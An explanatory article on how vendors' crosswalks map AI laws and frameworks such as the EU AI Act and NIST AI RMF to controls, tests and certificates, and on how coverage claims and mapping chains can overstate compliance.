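# How vendors' mappings of AI rules become the standard that auditors apply

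## What a crosswalk is and who writes, audits and relies on one

A crosswalk, also called a mapping, is a table that matches the parts of one rule, standard or framework to the parts of another. In AI governance, crosswalks mostly link the broad duties in official texts to controls, which are the specific measures an organisation says it has in place. Companies that sell compliance software, audits or certificates write many of these tables. They break a duty into numbered controls, attach tests to the controls, and publish a mapping back to the law or standard. Auditors then check the controls. A customer who reads the resulting certificate sees the name of the law, but the auditor may never have tested anything against the law's text.

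Hiring software is a good example because several laws apply to it at once. On 15 June 2026 PageUp, which sells recruitment software, announced that it had completed a certification by Warden AI, a firm that audits hiring tools for bias. PageUp (2026) said the aim was "alignment with evolving employment-related AI regulations" and named New York City's Local Law 144, the EU AI Act, Colorado's SB205 and California's fair employment statute. But Colorado's governor had signed the repeal of SB205 a month earlier, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit delays it.

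Another Warden client, the recruiting-software company Whippy, has published more detail about what Warden checks. According to Whippy (2026), Warden creates thousands of synthetic candidates who are identical except for sex, race or ethnicity, runs them through the AI recruiter, and compares the scores. A ratio above 0.80 between groups is a pass. Warden evaluated 7,760 profiles in April 2026 and gave Whippy a score of 0.98 out of 1.

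A Warden audit gives the buyer a decent answer about bias, but whether it also meets a legal requirement depends on the law. On its Colorado page, Whippy explains that Warden runs "the same two-method audit it runs everywhere else" (one of the methods compares selection and scoring rates across groups) and concedes that the report "isn't a legal certification". Colorado's new act is mostly about things other than bias. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* lists disclosures after an adverse outcome, a right to correct wrong personal data, and a right to request meaningful human review. Warden's two methods measure none of these. Discrimination by hiring software remains illegal under Colorado's older anti-discrimination law, and a bias test does bear on that, so Classet, a competing vendor with its own product to promote, goes a little far when it argues that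 a bias audit "doesn't answer anything Colorado now asks". The audit fits New York's law much more closely, because Local Law 144 itself requires an annual independent bias audit with published results.

### From the official text to the buyer's decision

Seven steps separate a law from somebody's decision to trust a certificate. The table gives the usual arrangement, from which individual cases depart.

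| Step | Who acts | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Official text | Legislature, regulator or standards body | Taxpayers, or the standards body's members and customers |
| Control | The AI vendor, a compliance-software company or a private standard-setter | The AI vendor, in fees or staff time |
| Mapping | Software companies, trade associations, consultants, sometimes a regulator | The publisher, who may recover the cost through sales |
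| Test | The auditor, or software acting for the auditor | The AI vendor |
| Evidence | The vendor's staff and systems, or the auditor | The AI vendor |
| Audit report | The auditor or certifying body | The AI vendor |
| Reliance | Buyers, insurers, regulators | Nobody pays to read the report, but those who rely on it share the cost if it is wrong |

The AI vendor pays for most of the steps in the middle of this chain and chooses the auditor. Whippy, for example, wrote that it "brought in" a third party.

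The mapping step involves the most varied group of organisations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a public list of crosswalks to its own AI framework. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* credits them to Microsoft, the software trade association BSA, the American standards committee INCITS, and public bodies in Singapore, Korea and Japan, among others. NIST wrote a few itself. Its staff check that each submission reflects the framework accurately, maps it to a resource that is free online, and carries no advertising. A listing does not imply that NIST endorses the other document or that either text fully covers the other. Many crosswalks are not on the list. In November 2026 the consultant-style *AI Adoption Controls Framework* added one that covers all 72 items of NIST's framework, with 47 met directly by a control and 25 in part. Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF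 1.0*, discloses more than most publishers do about how a mapping was made, recording that he drafted it with AI assistance on 9 November and reviewed it the next day.

Buyers rely on certificates mainly to save time. *Fair, transparent and audited*, a page by inploi, another Warden client, quotes an unnamed customer who called the assurance "a shortcut through what would've been six months of risk assessment". Insurers have begun to rely on certificates too. In February 2026 ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voice agents, announced an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents. Regulators become involved where a statute gives credit for following a recognised framework.

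### Principles, controls, criteria, tests and evidence

People in this trade use five terms loosely, though they mean different things. A principle states an aim without specifying how to tell whether a company has met it, as in "hiring software should treat applicants fairly". A control is a specific measure, usually with a number and an owner; a vendor might make its head of product responsible for a bias check before each new model goes live. A criterion is the benchmark an auditor uses to judge whether the controls are adequate, which for Warden is the 0.80 ratio. A test is the check itself, which here means running the matched profiles and comparing scores. Evidence is whatever supports the result, such as the logged scores of 7,760 synthetic candidates.

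Of these, the criterion is the easiest to overlook, but it determines whether a tool passes. The 0.80 figure comes from the "four-fifths rule" in US employment practice, which compares the rates at which an employer selects real applicants from different groups. Some gap is unsurprising there because real applicants differ in many ways. Warden's profiles differ in only one characteristic, so an even-handed tool ought to score very near 1.0. A pass mark of 0.80 would in principle let through a tool that marked women down by almost a fifth compared with otherwise identical men. No legislature chose that pass mark for this use, though Whippy's score of 0.98 is well above it.

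Auditors often have to work out criteria for themselves, because the law gives them a duty but little guidance. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) uses methods from financial auditing to derive criteria for New York's bias audits from the text of Local Law 144. The paper, written by people who had carried out such audits, cautioned that AI auditing was only beginning to develop the quality safeguards that financial auditing already has.

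Three more terms describe the end result, and all three appear in one press release. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software that accounting firms use to run audits, announced in May that its AI agents had gained AIUC-1 certification.

- An attestation is an accountant's report giving an opinion on an organisation's claims. Fieldguide's SOC 2 report, on its security controls, is one.
- A certification is a statement by a certifying body that a product or organisation meets a standard. Fieldguide holds one for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, as well as the new one for AIUC-1.
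- An accreditation is a formal finding by another body that the auditor or certifier is competent and impartial. ANAB, the American accreditation board, has given one to Schellman, Fieldguide's AIUC-1 auditor, for ISO/IEC 42001 work.

"Accreditation" can mean different kinds of approval. CEPA reports that the UK Accreditation Service, a national body that judges certifiers, accredited the British Standards Institution for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2026. The audit firm Sensiba has announced a "provisional AIUC-1 auditor accreditation", which is approval to audit against one private standard. Both may be sound, but a reader still needs to know who gave the accreditation and whether that body earns more when more auditors join.

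### The NIST framework, and why official texts are so broad

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework released in January 2023, is the most common official text in American crosswalks. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides it into four functions: govern (policies and responsibilities), map (the system's context and possible harms), measure (testing and monitoring) and manage (deciding what to do about the risks). These contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each a sentence or short paragraph describing an outcome. Map 1.5 reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented."

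To satisfy that sentence, a bank's board could spend months setting numerical limits for each product, while another company could file a page that says "our tolerance for risk is moderate." Measure 2.7 is just as loose. It calls for a documented evaluation of the system's security and resilience but doesn't specify which attacks to try, how often, or what result should stop a launch.

NIST states that the actions in its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) "do not constitute a checklist", and organisations may choose among the subcategories. There is no official certification for the framework, so a vendor's claim to be "NIST AI RMF compliant" has no settled meaning until the vendor explains which subcategories it chose and how it interpreted them. The framework now carries a notice that it is being revised, and that the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references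 to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Version 1.0 has a category on workforce diversity and a subcategory on environmental impact, so existing crosswalks may soon refer to text that NIST has deleted.

One reason a public body might write guidance in general terms is that the technology changes faster than documents do. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) states that new technical solutions are expected to "continue to reshape the details of implementation". A precise instruction written that month on how to contain an agent might have been obsolete by spring.

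AI rules are also written in general terms because they have to cover many uses. NIST describes its framework as "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic", so that a hospital and a car maker can both use it. Guidance for a single industry can still be general, because uses vary within the industry too. OCC (2026), the US national bank regulator's guide for its examiners, covers credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service, among other uses. It consists of an overarching principle, six pillars and a set of controls that the agency labels "illustrative".

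Staffing is probably another reason, though agencies seldom say so in writing. Drafting detailed tests, trying them out and keeping them current takes engineers, whom regulators mostly do not have. The EU's AI Act does not define a detailed standard for quality management, as BSI notes, so the European Commission openly asked the standards bodies to write one. They published it in July 2026, two years after the Act.

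When a duty is this broad, someone must later choose the threshold, the sample, the frequency, the tester, the systems in scope and the records that count as proof. Each choice can make the duty more or less demanding, and in the hiring case a private company made nearly all of them.

### How to recognise a de facto standard, dilution and capture

A de facto standard is a set of requirements that people must meet in practice although no law prescribes it. Evidence of one can be found in purchasing terms and insurance contracts. A certificate has become a de facto standard when a vendor loses business for lacking it, even though the vendor can show by other means that it obeys the law. The inploi customer's remark shows that a Warden certificate is convenient, but not that a vendor needs one to sell.

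Dilution is the loss of a rule's content on the way to controls, tests and a certificate. A reader can find it by listing the duties in the official text and asking, for each one, whether any test behind the certificate would fail if the company breached it. A vendor's customers could refuse every request for human review without changing the vendor's bias score, so a claim that the bias audit covers Colorado's SB 26-189 dilutes the act. A certificate limited to bias in scoring would not. Whippy does part of this exercise on its European page, *EU AI Act* (2026), which lists the Act's wider duties, including risk management and human oversight, and warns that no audit report replaces the Act's own conformity assessment. The same page also describes the product as "audited against" the Act.

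Capture means control or undue influence over the criteria, or over the auditor, by those who profit from the result. Payment alone does not establish capture, since companies also pay their own financial auditors. Better evidence would be a pass mark that dropped after clients complained, or an auditor who lost work after failing too many clients. Capture is absent where people with no income from certificates can set or veto the criteria and a failed audit stays failed. Many arrangements fall in between, where someone has the opportunity for such influence but there is no sign that they have used it. Warden and Fieldguide are two examples. Warden audits with proprietary datasets and benchmarks and sells to the companies it certifies. Fieldguide, which passed the AIUC-1 audit, also sells a platform on which other auditors can conduct AIUC-1 audits, so it gains if the standard spreads.

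### The case for private translation

Somebody has to turn broad principles into specific tests. An engineer cannot carry out "security and resilience" but can run a given set of attacks on a given schedule and report how many succeeded. AIUC-1 provides tests of this kind, with thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents and repeat testing at least every quarter. People can dispute whether these are the right tests, but a product can fail them. A company could probably fail NIST's Map 1.5 only by writing nothing down. Private bodies can also update their standards more often. According to Sensiba, AIUC-1 changes every quarter, while NIST's core text has not changed since January 2023.

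The other argument for crosswalks is that they cut costs. *AI Trust OS* (2026) proposes a system for automated compliance monitoring that ran its checks once and mapped the results to five frameworks: SOC 2, two ISO standards, the EU AI Act and the US health-privacy law HIPAA. The paper presents this as a way to spare companies from gathering evidence again for each framework's audit. The savings could determine whether a small company complies with some of these frameworks at all.

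In the same experiment, the system relied on a check of where the company's cloud storage was located when it dealt with the EU Act's Article 10, on data governance. Article 10 is largely about whether the data used to train and test a model are relevant, representative and examined for bias, and a server's location has almost no bearing on that. The worry is that a table of results would still show Article 10 as covered.

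*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) argues that most crosswalks match control to control and pay too little attention to whether the two texts have the same legal status, govern the same subject, or mean the same thing by risk. Where the texts differ in these ways, the mapping "silently fails", and nothing in the table alerts the reader. Even careful mappings can leave material out. *UGAF-ITS* (2026), a framework for AI in transport systems, consolidates 154 obligations from ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and NIST's framework into twelve controls that an engineering team can work with. The 154 exclude items that could not be turned into technical controls. The paper discloses this, but a buyer who saw only the twelve controls would have no way of knowing.

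## Splitting a rule into numbered controls and mapping them

Anyone who maps a rule has to make judgements about how to divide the text, which control to match to each piece, how close each match is, what reason to record, and who should check the result. Most published tables show only which control was matched to which piece of text.

The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition, Article 5(1)(f), is short enough to follow through the whole procedure. It forbids companies to sell or use an AI system that infers people's emotions at work or in education, unless the system is there for medical or safety reasons. A mapper could treat the ban as one element or split it into the activity, the two settings and the exception. Splitting a rule more finely exposes more omissions but takes longer. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations,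 Frameworks, and Guidelines*, imagine a document with 10 broad concepts, 100 narrower ones and 1,000 detailed ones, and warn that mapping all 1,000 may take far more time than is practical. The paper, usually cited as NIST IR 8477, is NIST's official method for mapping cybersecurity and privacy texts, and people who map AI rules have borrowed it.

The Secure Controls Framework (SCF) is a control catalogue. Its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* (2026) maps the whole ban to one control, AAT-19.7, which requires mechanisms to prohibit the sale, deployment or use of AI that infers a person's emotions from observed characteristics. This control shows that a control can be stricter than the law as well as weaker, because it is not limited to workplaces and schools and has no medical exception. A clinic that followed it would give up software for spotting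 distress in patients who cannot speak, which Article 5(1)(f) allows.

The SCF labels this pair "Intersects With", meaning that the texts overlap but each contains something the other lacks, and gives it a strength of 8. The article looks more like a subset of the control, because the control bans nearly everything the article bans and much else. The only reasoning in the row is the word "functional", and the notes column is empty.

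Scarfone and colleagues recommend a fuller record. The mapper should first write down who will use the table, why, what kinds of item it matches, in which direction, and how exhaustively. The mapper should then map a representative sample, have other experts review it to catch individual bias, and record a reason for every pair. The paper also advises against listing every weak link, because a table full of them loses its value. A company selling compliance software has some incentive to ignore that advice, since a table with more links looks more complete.

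### What a row in a mapping can state

A plain crosswalk records only that two items are related. Scarfone and colleagues point out that its users still have to read both documents to learn how the items are related. They consider it suitable for mappers with few resources or for a first draft that someone will refine later.

A supportive mapping also records how one item helps achieve the other. The helping item can be an example of how to achieve the other, an integral part of it, or a prerequisite. An online course is an example of how to meet a duty to train staff, since classroom teaching would also meet it. Keeping logs is an integral part of a duty to keep and review them. This style also has a label for items that contradict each other, which is useful when a privacy law requires a company to delete data that a security standard requires it to keep.

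A set-theory mapping treats each item as a set of contents and describes how the two sets overlap, using one of five possible relations. In the table below, each number stands for one thing a company must do, and the legal duty comes first.

| Relation of duty to control | Duty and control | Does carrying out the control meet the duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | {1, 2} and {1, 2} | Yes |
| Subset of | {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3} | Yes, and the company does more than it must |
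| Superset of | {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2} | In part |
| Intersects with | {1, 2} and {2, 3} | In part |
| No relationship | {1, 2} and {3, 4} | No |

"Subset of" and "superset of" have opposite meanings, so a reader has to know which document the publisher put first. "Intersects with" is the least informative label when checking compliance, because it shows that something is missing but not what. NIST's method can automatically convert "equal", "subset of" and "superset of" into the supportive style, but an expert has to review "intersects with" rows again.

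The mapper must also choose whether to compare items by their wording (syntactic), their meaning (semantic), or what happens when someone carries them out (functional). The choice can change the result. For example, NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks both contain a sentence on managing identities and credentials. The sentences differ only in word order and in whether they say "users" or "individuals". They intersect when compared by wording but are equal when compared by meaning, provided both terms refer to the same people.

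NIST accepts mappings from outsiders in all three styles through its National Online Informative References (OLIR) programme. For example, an expert on an industry security standard can fill in NIST's template to map that standard to a NIST publication, using their own judgement to choose the relation. If the submission meets the programme's requirements, NIST makes the mapping available through an online reference tool.

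OLIR covers NIST's cybersecurity and privacy publications. NIST lists its AI crosswalks separately, and OLIR does not cover mappings between two documents from other publishers, such as the SCF's table for the EU AI Act. The table's heading includes "NIST IR 8477-Based" because the SCF borrowed NIST's notation, but a buyer could easily think this means NIST checked the rows.

### Three published mappings

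NIST's website has a simple crosswalk between its AI framework and ISO/IEC 42001. The table lists framework subcategories in one column and ISO clauses in the other, but doesn't give the type or strength of each match. Measure 2.7, the subcategory on security and resilience, is matched to seven ISO items. They include roles and responsibilities, data for development, and alignment with other company policies, and none has "security" in its title. A company could complete most of them without testing its system by trying to attack it.

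This table, based on the final draft of the ISO standard, also has small errors, such as labelling item B.2.2 "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another. All 59 subcategories under govern, map and measure have at least one ISO clause beside them, so a reader looking only for blanks would find none. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, which covers a draft standard on AI impact assessments, is coarser but more useful in one respect, because it marks missing matches with a dash. Eight of the framework's 19 categories have a dash, including all four on managing risks.

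The Secure Controls Framework maps the Act paragraph by paragraph and gives each row of the mapping a relation and a strength between 0 and 10. Scarfone and colleagues define no such strength score. The mapping shows its gaps, and 14 of the 24 rows for Article 5, on prohibited practices, have no control. Most of those 14 concern police use of live biometric identification, so the gaps matter little to a typical software company.

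The row for Article 6(1) is a bigger problem. Under that paragraph, an AI product is high-risk only if certain EU safety laws both cover it (or the product it protects) and require an outside assessment. The SCF's control, AAT-09.1, applies the high-risk label if any one of three conditions holds, and only one of them resembles anything in Article 6(1). The row has a strength of 8, the same as the emotion-recognition row, even though this mismatch concerns which products are subject to the law's heaviest duties.

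Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, uses a different design. *The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025) describes 42 controls linked to about 50 risk scenarios of 15 types. Credo AI's staff first restate a regulation as "policy requirements", in simpler language with citations to the original. For each requirement, they then look for the smallest set of controls that would satisfy it. The controls are deliberately abstract, and each has a "configuration", a list of concrete tasks that depends on the law and the use. New York City's Local Law 144, for instance, maps to a general control on fairness testing, and the configuration requires the company to calculate disparate impact, the difference in outcomes between groups.

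This design lets one control serve several laws with different requirements, but it moves much of the difficulty into the configuration. The paper does not cover how to construct the right configuration, and the customer's governance staff have to choose one, starting from Credo AI's guidance. For a control on access to AI systems, that guidance lists the evidence to keep, such as written access policies, configuration files and audit logs. This evidence would show that access controls exist, but a reviewer would still have to judge whether the right people have access.

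Eisenberg and colleagues validated the framework by mapping it to the Colorado AI Act, which Colorado has since repealed. Such a mapping can show that every duty in a law has a matching control, but not whether a company carries out that control. The paper leaves that question to "external compliance mechanisms". *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), which promotes its own complementary product, calls Credo AI's framework the most mature of its kind but warns that a perfectly mapped control can be "silently unenforced".

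### Article 4 and a row marked "Equal"

Article 4 of the EU AI Act concerns AI literacy. In the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. The SCF maps Article 4 to a single control, AAT-13.1, and gives the match its top rating, "Equal" with a strength of 10.

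The SCF's table dates from 27 March 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) later replaced Article 4 with a weaker version, which entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The table below shows both versions beside the control.

| | Article 4 before the amendment | Article 4 now | Control AAT-13.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required action | Take measures "to ensure" AI literacy | Take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" | Have mechanisms to ensure that proficiency requirements are "defined, assessed and documented" |
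| Level to reach | "Sufficient", to the organisation's "best extent" | No guaranteed level for any individual | Whatever the organisation defines |
| People covered | Staff and others who operate or use AI on the organisation's behalf | The same | "Operator and practitioner" |
| Things to consider | People's knowledge, experience, education and training; the context of use; the people on whom the organisation uses the AI | The same | None listed |
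| Written record | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required |

A lender might require its loan officers to pass a short quiz on its credit-scoring model. Half of them fail, and the lender files the scores and does nothing more. It satisfies the wording of AAT-13.1 because it has defined a requirement, assessed people against it and documented the result. It would have had trouble meeting the old Article 4, which called for measures to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. A second lender might run an excellent course every year but never have written down a proficiency requirement. It could well have met Article 4, but it would fail AAT-13.1. Each text requires something the other doesn't, so the right label in March was "intersects with".

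The SCF might reply that its comparison is functional, and that in practice a company that tests its staff will train the ones who do badly. Many companies would, but an auditor applying AAT-13.1 as written has no basis for failing one that doesn't.

The mismatch seems to have arisen because someone at the SCF adapted the control from a voluntary American framework and later paired it with the closest European duty. AAT-13.1 uses nearly the same words as Map 3.4 in NIST's AI framework, which requires that processes for "operator and practitioner proficiency" be "defined, assessed, and documented".

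The amendment has made Article 4 easier to satisfy. The European Union's reasons were that a strict duty to ensure literacy did not suit every kind of company and put an extra burden on smaller ones. A&O Shearman (2026), another law firm, describes the new duty as a binding "obligation of means", so a company must make an effort but need not achieve a particular result. That removes the largest gap between the law and the control, which was that the control did not require a "sufficient level" of literacy. It is still wrong to map the two as "equal", because a company can support its staff's learning without assessing anyone, and the lender that filed its quiz scores has done hardly anything to develop literacy.

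Anyone who relies on version 2026.1 of the SCF's table is also working from superseded text. The same regulation added two prohibitions to Article 5, on AI that generates sexual images of real people without their consent and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material, and the table, which dates from March, has no row for either. The new Article 4 gives future mappers some help by requiring the European Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply.

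### What a coverage percentage counts

Vendors often summarize a mapping as the percentage of items it covers. Suppose a law contains 20 duties, and a vendor's table lists at least one control for 16 of them. The controls meet six of those duties in full and partly address the other ten. The vendor can advertise 80% coverage (16 of 20) by including partial matches, while a strict reader who counts only the duties met in full would put it at 30% (6 of 20).

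The looser count is common. *AspisAI* (2026), a framework for automated compliance monitoring, reports coverage of 88.5% because 23 of its 26 requirements appear in at least one group of mapped items. Saxton's crosswalk of the NIST framework labels 47 matches as direct and 25 as partial, so readers can work out that it would score 100% by the looser count and 65% by the stricter one.

The compliance-information site TheArtOfService shows how confusing these figures can become. Its page *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0) vs EU AI Act* gives a headline coverage of 86%, while the page for the opposite direction, *EU AI Act vs NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, gives 56%. Lower down, both pages also give figures from a stricter review, in which work done for the NIST framework provides evidence for 25.6% of the Act's items and work done for the Act provides evidence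 for 66.7% of NIST's.

Adopting the NIST framework takes care of 25.6% of the EU Act. Someone who has adopted it will probably mistake the 86% figure for this coverage, but 86% is the share of NIST's items that point to something in the Act. The figures are easier to follow when sorted by whose items they count.

| Items counted | With any candidate mapping | With evidence after review |
|---|---|---|
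| NIST framework, 72 items | 62 (86%) | 48 (67%) |
| EU AI Act, 43 items | 25 (56% according to the site) | 11 (26%) |

The review removed more than half of the Act's matches. TheArtOfService explains that the headline figure counts items with at least one candidate mapping before any review, while the stricter figure keeps only mappings that survived an attempt to argue against them. The site adds that the two "are not meant to agree". This explanation is fair, but it appears well below the headline, and the same page lists "10 gaps" at the top and 32 "genuine gaps" further down. The headline figure is free, but the reviewed report with the reasoning costs $299.

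Some of the arithmetic on TheArtOfService's page is also wrong, and nobody seems to have read the page through before publishing it. Twenty-five of 43 is 58%, not the 56% printed there. With 25 items mapped, there should be 18 gaps, but the page lists 39 in the text and 0 in the header.

The publisher also chooses how many items to count. TheArtOfService divides the whole Act into 43 items, while the SCF divides Article 5 alone into 24 rows. Some of TheArtOfService's items also overlap, since Articles 17 and 20 appear both on their own and inside a combined item for Articles 16 to 22. A publisher could raise its percentage by splitting the articles it covers well and combining the ones it covers badly. A percentage is hard to interpret unless the publisher also provides the list of items and the test for counting an item as covered.

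### Why overlap does not carry through a chain

TheArtOfService lists 1,016 frameworks, which make 515,620 possible pairs, too many to compare by hand. The usual solution is to map every document to one central catalogue, which takes only 1,016 mappings, and to treat two documents as linked when they share a control. The SCF and Credo AI's framework can both serve as this catalogue. Certificate schemes such as AIUC-1 and the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix also come with mappings to several frameworks.

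A law can overlap a control, and that control can overlap a standard, even if the law and the standard have nothing in common. This happens if the law requires {1, 2}, the control consists of {2, 3} and the standard requires {3, 4}. Published tables can produce such chains. TheArtOfService links Article 4, on AI literacy, to NIST's Govern 4.1, on fostering critical thinking and a safety-first mindset. The table on NIST's site links Govern 4.1 to an ISO item headed "Suppliers". Software that joined the two tables could present a company's supplier checks as evidence that its staff understand AI.

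"Equal" carries through a chain of mappings, and so does "subset of" if it runs the same way at each step. If a duty lies wholly inside a control, and the control lies wholly inside a clause of a standard, then the duty lies inside the clause. But a central catalogue usually places two duties inside one broad control. Suppose the control covers actions 1 and 2, and one law requires only 1 while another requires only 2. A company that has done only 1 can then show an auditor a control that appears in both mappings, even though it has done nothing for the second law.

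Credo AI's documentation control could be misused by treating one document as enough for every requirement mapped to the control. Eisenberg and colleagues map it to the EU Act's technical documentation and to disclosure requirements in Colorado's law and ISO/IEC 42001. A technical file for European authorities is a very different document from a notice to a Colorado consumer. Credo AI's configurations guard against this mistake by listing separate tasks for each law, but that protection is lost when someone exports a table with only the control's name and a tick.

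Scarfone and colleagues similarly warn that in supportive mappings, the way A supports B may differ from the way B supports C, since each mapper had a particular purpose in mind. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* proposes a remedy for AI rules. Its combined taxonomy links every control back to each original clause and stores separate risk verdicts for the EU Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework. A company's own reassuring measurements then cannot overwrite the Act's classification of a system as high-risk.

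### Mapping by language models, and agreement between experts

Language models have made mappings very easy to produce. TheArtOfService advertises more than 316,000 and describes them as "AI-assisted interpretations". Spending five minutes checking each one would take a person about 13 years of full-time work.

There is little research on how well models do this. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) had five language models score how closely pairs of AI safety documents correspond on 15 kinds of activity, and compared the models with one another over nine pairs. Human annotators also scored two pairs. The paper reports a calibration gap between the models' scores and the human ones. Its test was easier than real mapping in one way, because the researchers had fixed in advance which activities to extract from the documents and how to classify them. They worked only in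 Japanese and leave open whether another language would change the results. The experiment measures the distance between sets of scores, so it does not yield an accuracy rate that a buyer could apply to a vendor's table.

*AppSec Core* (2026), a model of secure software development, compares human and automatic mapping more directly. One person curated its mappings, and a separate layer links items by similarity. The curated mappings agreed with an outside reference far better than the similarity links did. In a check of 138 pairs, agreement was well above what shuffling the items at random produced. According to the paper, no independent expert has reviewed the curator's judgements, for lack of funding, and nobody has measured whether a second rater would agree with them.

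Raw percent agreement between raters makes a mapping look more reliable than it is, because most pairs of clauses from two long documents are unrelated. If two people each mark 90% of pairs "unrelated" at random, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If two experts each marked 90% of pairs "unrelated" and agreed on 90% of all pairs, their kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is only moderate.

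Neither paper gives such a figure for human experts. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* leaves a rigorous analysis to future work, and *AppSec Core* says its most important next step is an independent review that measures agreement. Without that figure, it is hard to tell whether a model's answer that differs from an expert's is a mistake or a reading another expert would share.

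Checking one mapping against another is a weak substitute, because a mapping can match another and repeat its errors. Earlier preprints from the *AppSec Core* project reported 97.46% agreement with the SCF's cross-references over 355 items, but this agreement could include errors in the SCF's mapping. *AspisAI* reports that its software reached the expected verdict in all 11 of its test cases and found all three gaps that the researchers had planted. The researchers had used their own mapping to decide the right answers beforehand, so the result is good evidence that the software applies the mapping correctly but very little evidence that the mapping fits the law.

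## Turning a control into a pass-or-fail test

After a mapping pairs a legal duty with a control, someone must decide whether a company carries out the control. Many companies leave much of this to a compliance platform, software that supplies controls, policy templates and tests, collects evidence and passes it to an auditor. Vanta, Drata and Secureframe each sell a platform that covers ISO/IEC 42001 as well as SOC 2 and other security standards, and they explain the test logic in some detail on their public help pages.

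### How the software reaches a verdict

According to Vanta's guide for developers, a customer first connects the platform to systems it already uses, such as its cloud provider or staff directory. The connector sends records to Vanta, which sorts them by type (user accounts, laptops, training records and so on). A test then applies one rule to every record of a type, such as requiring user accounts to have multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) turned on. The result counts towards every control the test is mapped to, and those controls count towards the frameworks the customer is trying to meet.

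Suppose a company has 200 user accounts and a new contractor hasn't turned on multi-factor authentication. One failing account normally fails the whole test, so the status changes from "OK" to "needs attention" under every framework that shares the control. Vanta runs its automated tests hourly, so the status should return to "OK" soon after the contractor fixes the setting.

Connectors can't read everything, so vendors also use templates and uploads. Drata's *ISO 42001 Framework Overview* offers policies for customers to adapt and a template for an entire AI management system. Secureframe's *Test types and tracking fields* describes three sources of evidence. Integration tests read connected tools, platform tests track tasks inside Secureframe such as staff accepting a policy, and upload tests require someone to attach a file.

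The dashboard software also has faults. Vanta's *Product Updates* (2026) mentions a November fix for larger customers, who until then could see conflicting results for the same control on different pages.

### Four kinds of test

Secureframe's categories depend on where the evidence comes from. Someone judging an AI certificate needs to know what a pass proves, so it helps to separate tests of documents, settings, activities and performance. Most of the examples below come from two Drata pages: a help-centre list of about 150 numbered tests, and *Example Evidence for Not Monitored Controls (ISO 42001)*, which covers the controls for which customers have to upload evidence themselves.

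| Kind of test | Example | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Document | DCF-800, "AI Governance Policy" | The company has a policy on file |
| Setting | Test 215, "AWS IAM Password Minimum Length" | The company's Amazon cloud account requires passwords of at least 14 characters |
| Activity | Test 43, "Security Awareness Training Completed" | Every employee has a training certificate |
| Performance | Warden's bias audit of hiring software | Scores for different groups were close enough on the profiles tested |

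Document tests prove the least. Drata's Test 51, "Independent Board of Directors", checks whether the company has saved its directors' biographies. An auditor could read the biographies and judge whether the directors are independent, but the software doesn't. For the AI control DCF-811, "AI System Fairness and Bias Evaluation", Drata suggests uploading bias-testing reports, among other things. Such a report could show serious bias, and someone would have to read it to notice.

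Software has begun to check the uploads too. Secureframe (2025) announced an AI checker that flags missing documents, old dates and files that don't match the test's criteria. It should catch a company that attaches the wrong file, but it can't detect that nobody carries out the weekly review described in a company's policy.

Tests that read a system's settings are much more trustworthy, but only about those settings. Drata's Test 104, "Cloud Storage Public Access Disabled", matters for AI systems because a thief could copy a model or its training data from badly protected storage. But a chatbot running on correctly configured servers can still give dangerous medical advice. Some newer checks look for AI more directly. Vanta can now search a company's login systems for AI products its staff can use, although Vanta cautions in its release notes that the results show who has access, not how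 much they use it.

An activity test shows that something happened on a certain date. Price writes in *Understanding Upload Tests* that most of Secureframe's upload tests require new evidence once a year unless the customer chooses another interval. In his example, a company that finishes a penetration test (a simulated attack on its systems) on 15 March 2026 doesn't need another until 15 March 2027. An AI company that dated its safety testing the same way could replace its model four times between tests and still pass. Activity tests also provide little evidence of quality. Drata's DCF-809, "AI Practitioner Proficiency", lists both completed training and skills assessments as possible evidence, but people can complete a course without becoming proficient.

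Performance tests are the only kind that examine what the AI system does. None of the numbered tests in Drata's help centre measures an AI model's behaviour. Vanta offers such measurements through a partner, LatticeFlow AI, and displays the results on its Trust Center, a page where vendors share security documents with buyers. LatticeFlow AI also helped create COMPL-AI, a framework for assessing generative models against the EU AI Act.

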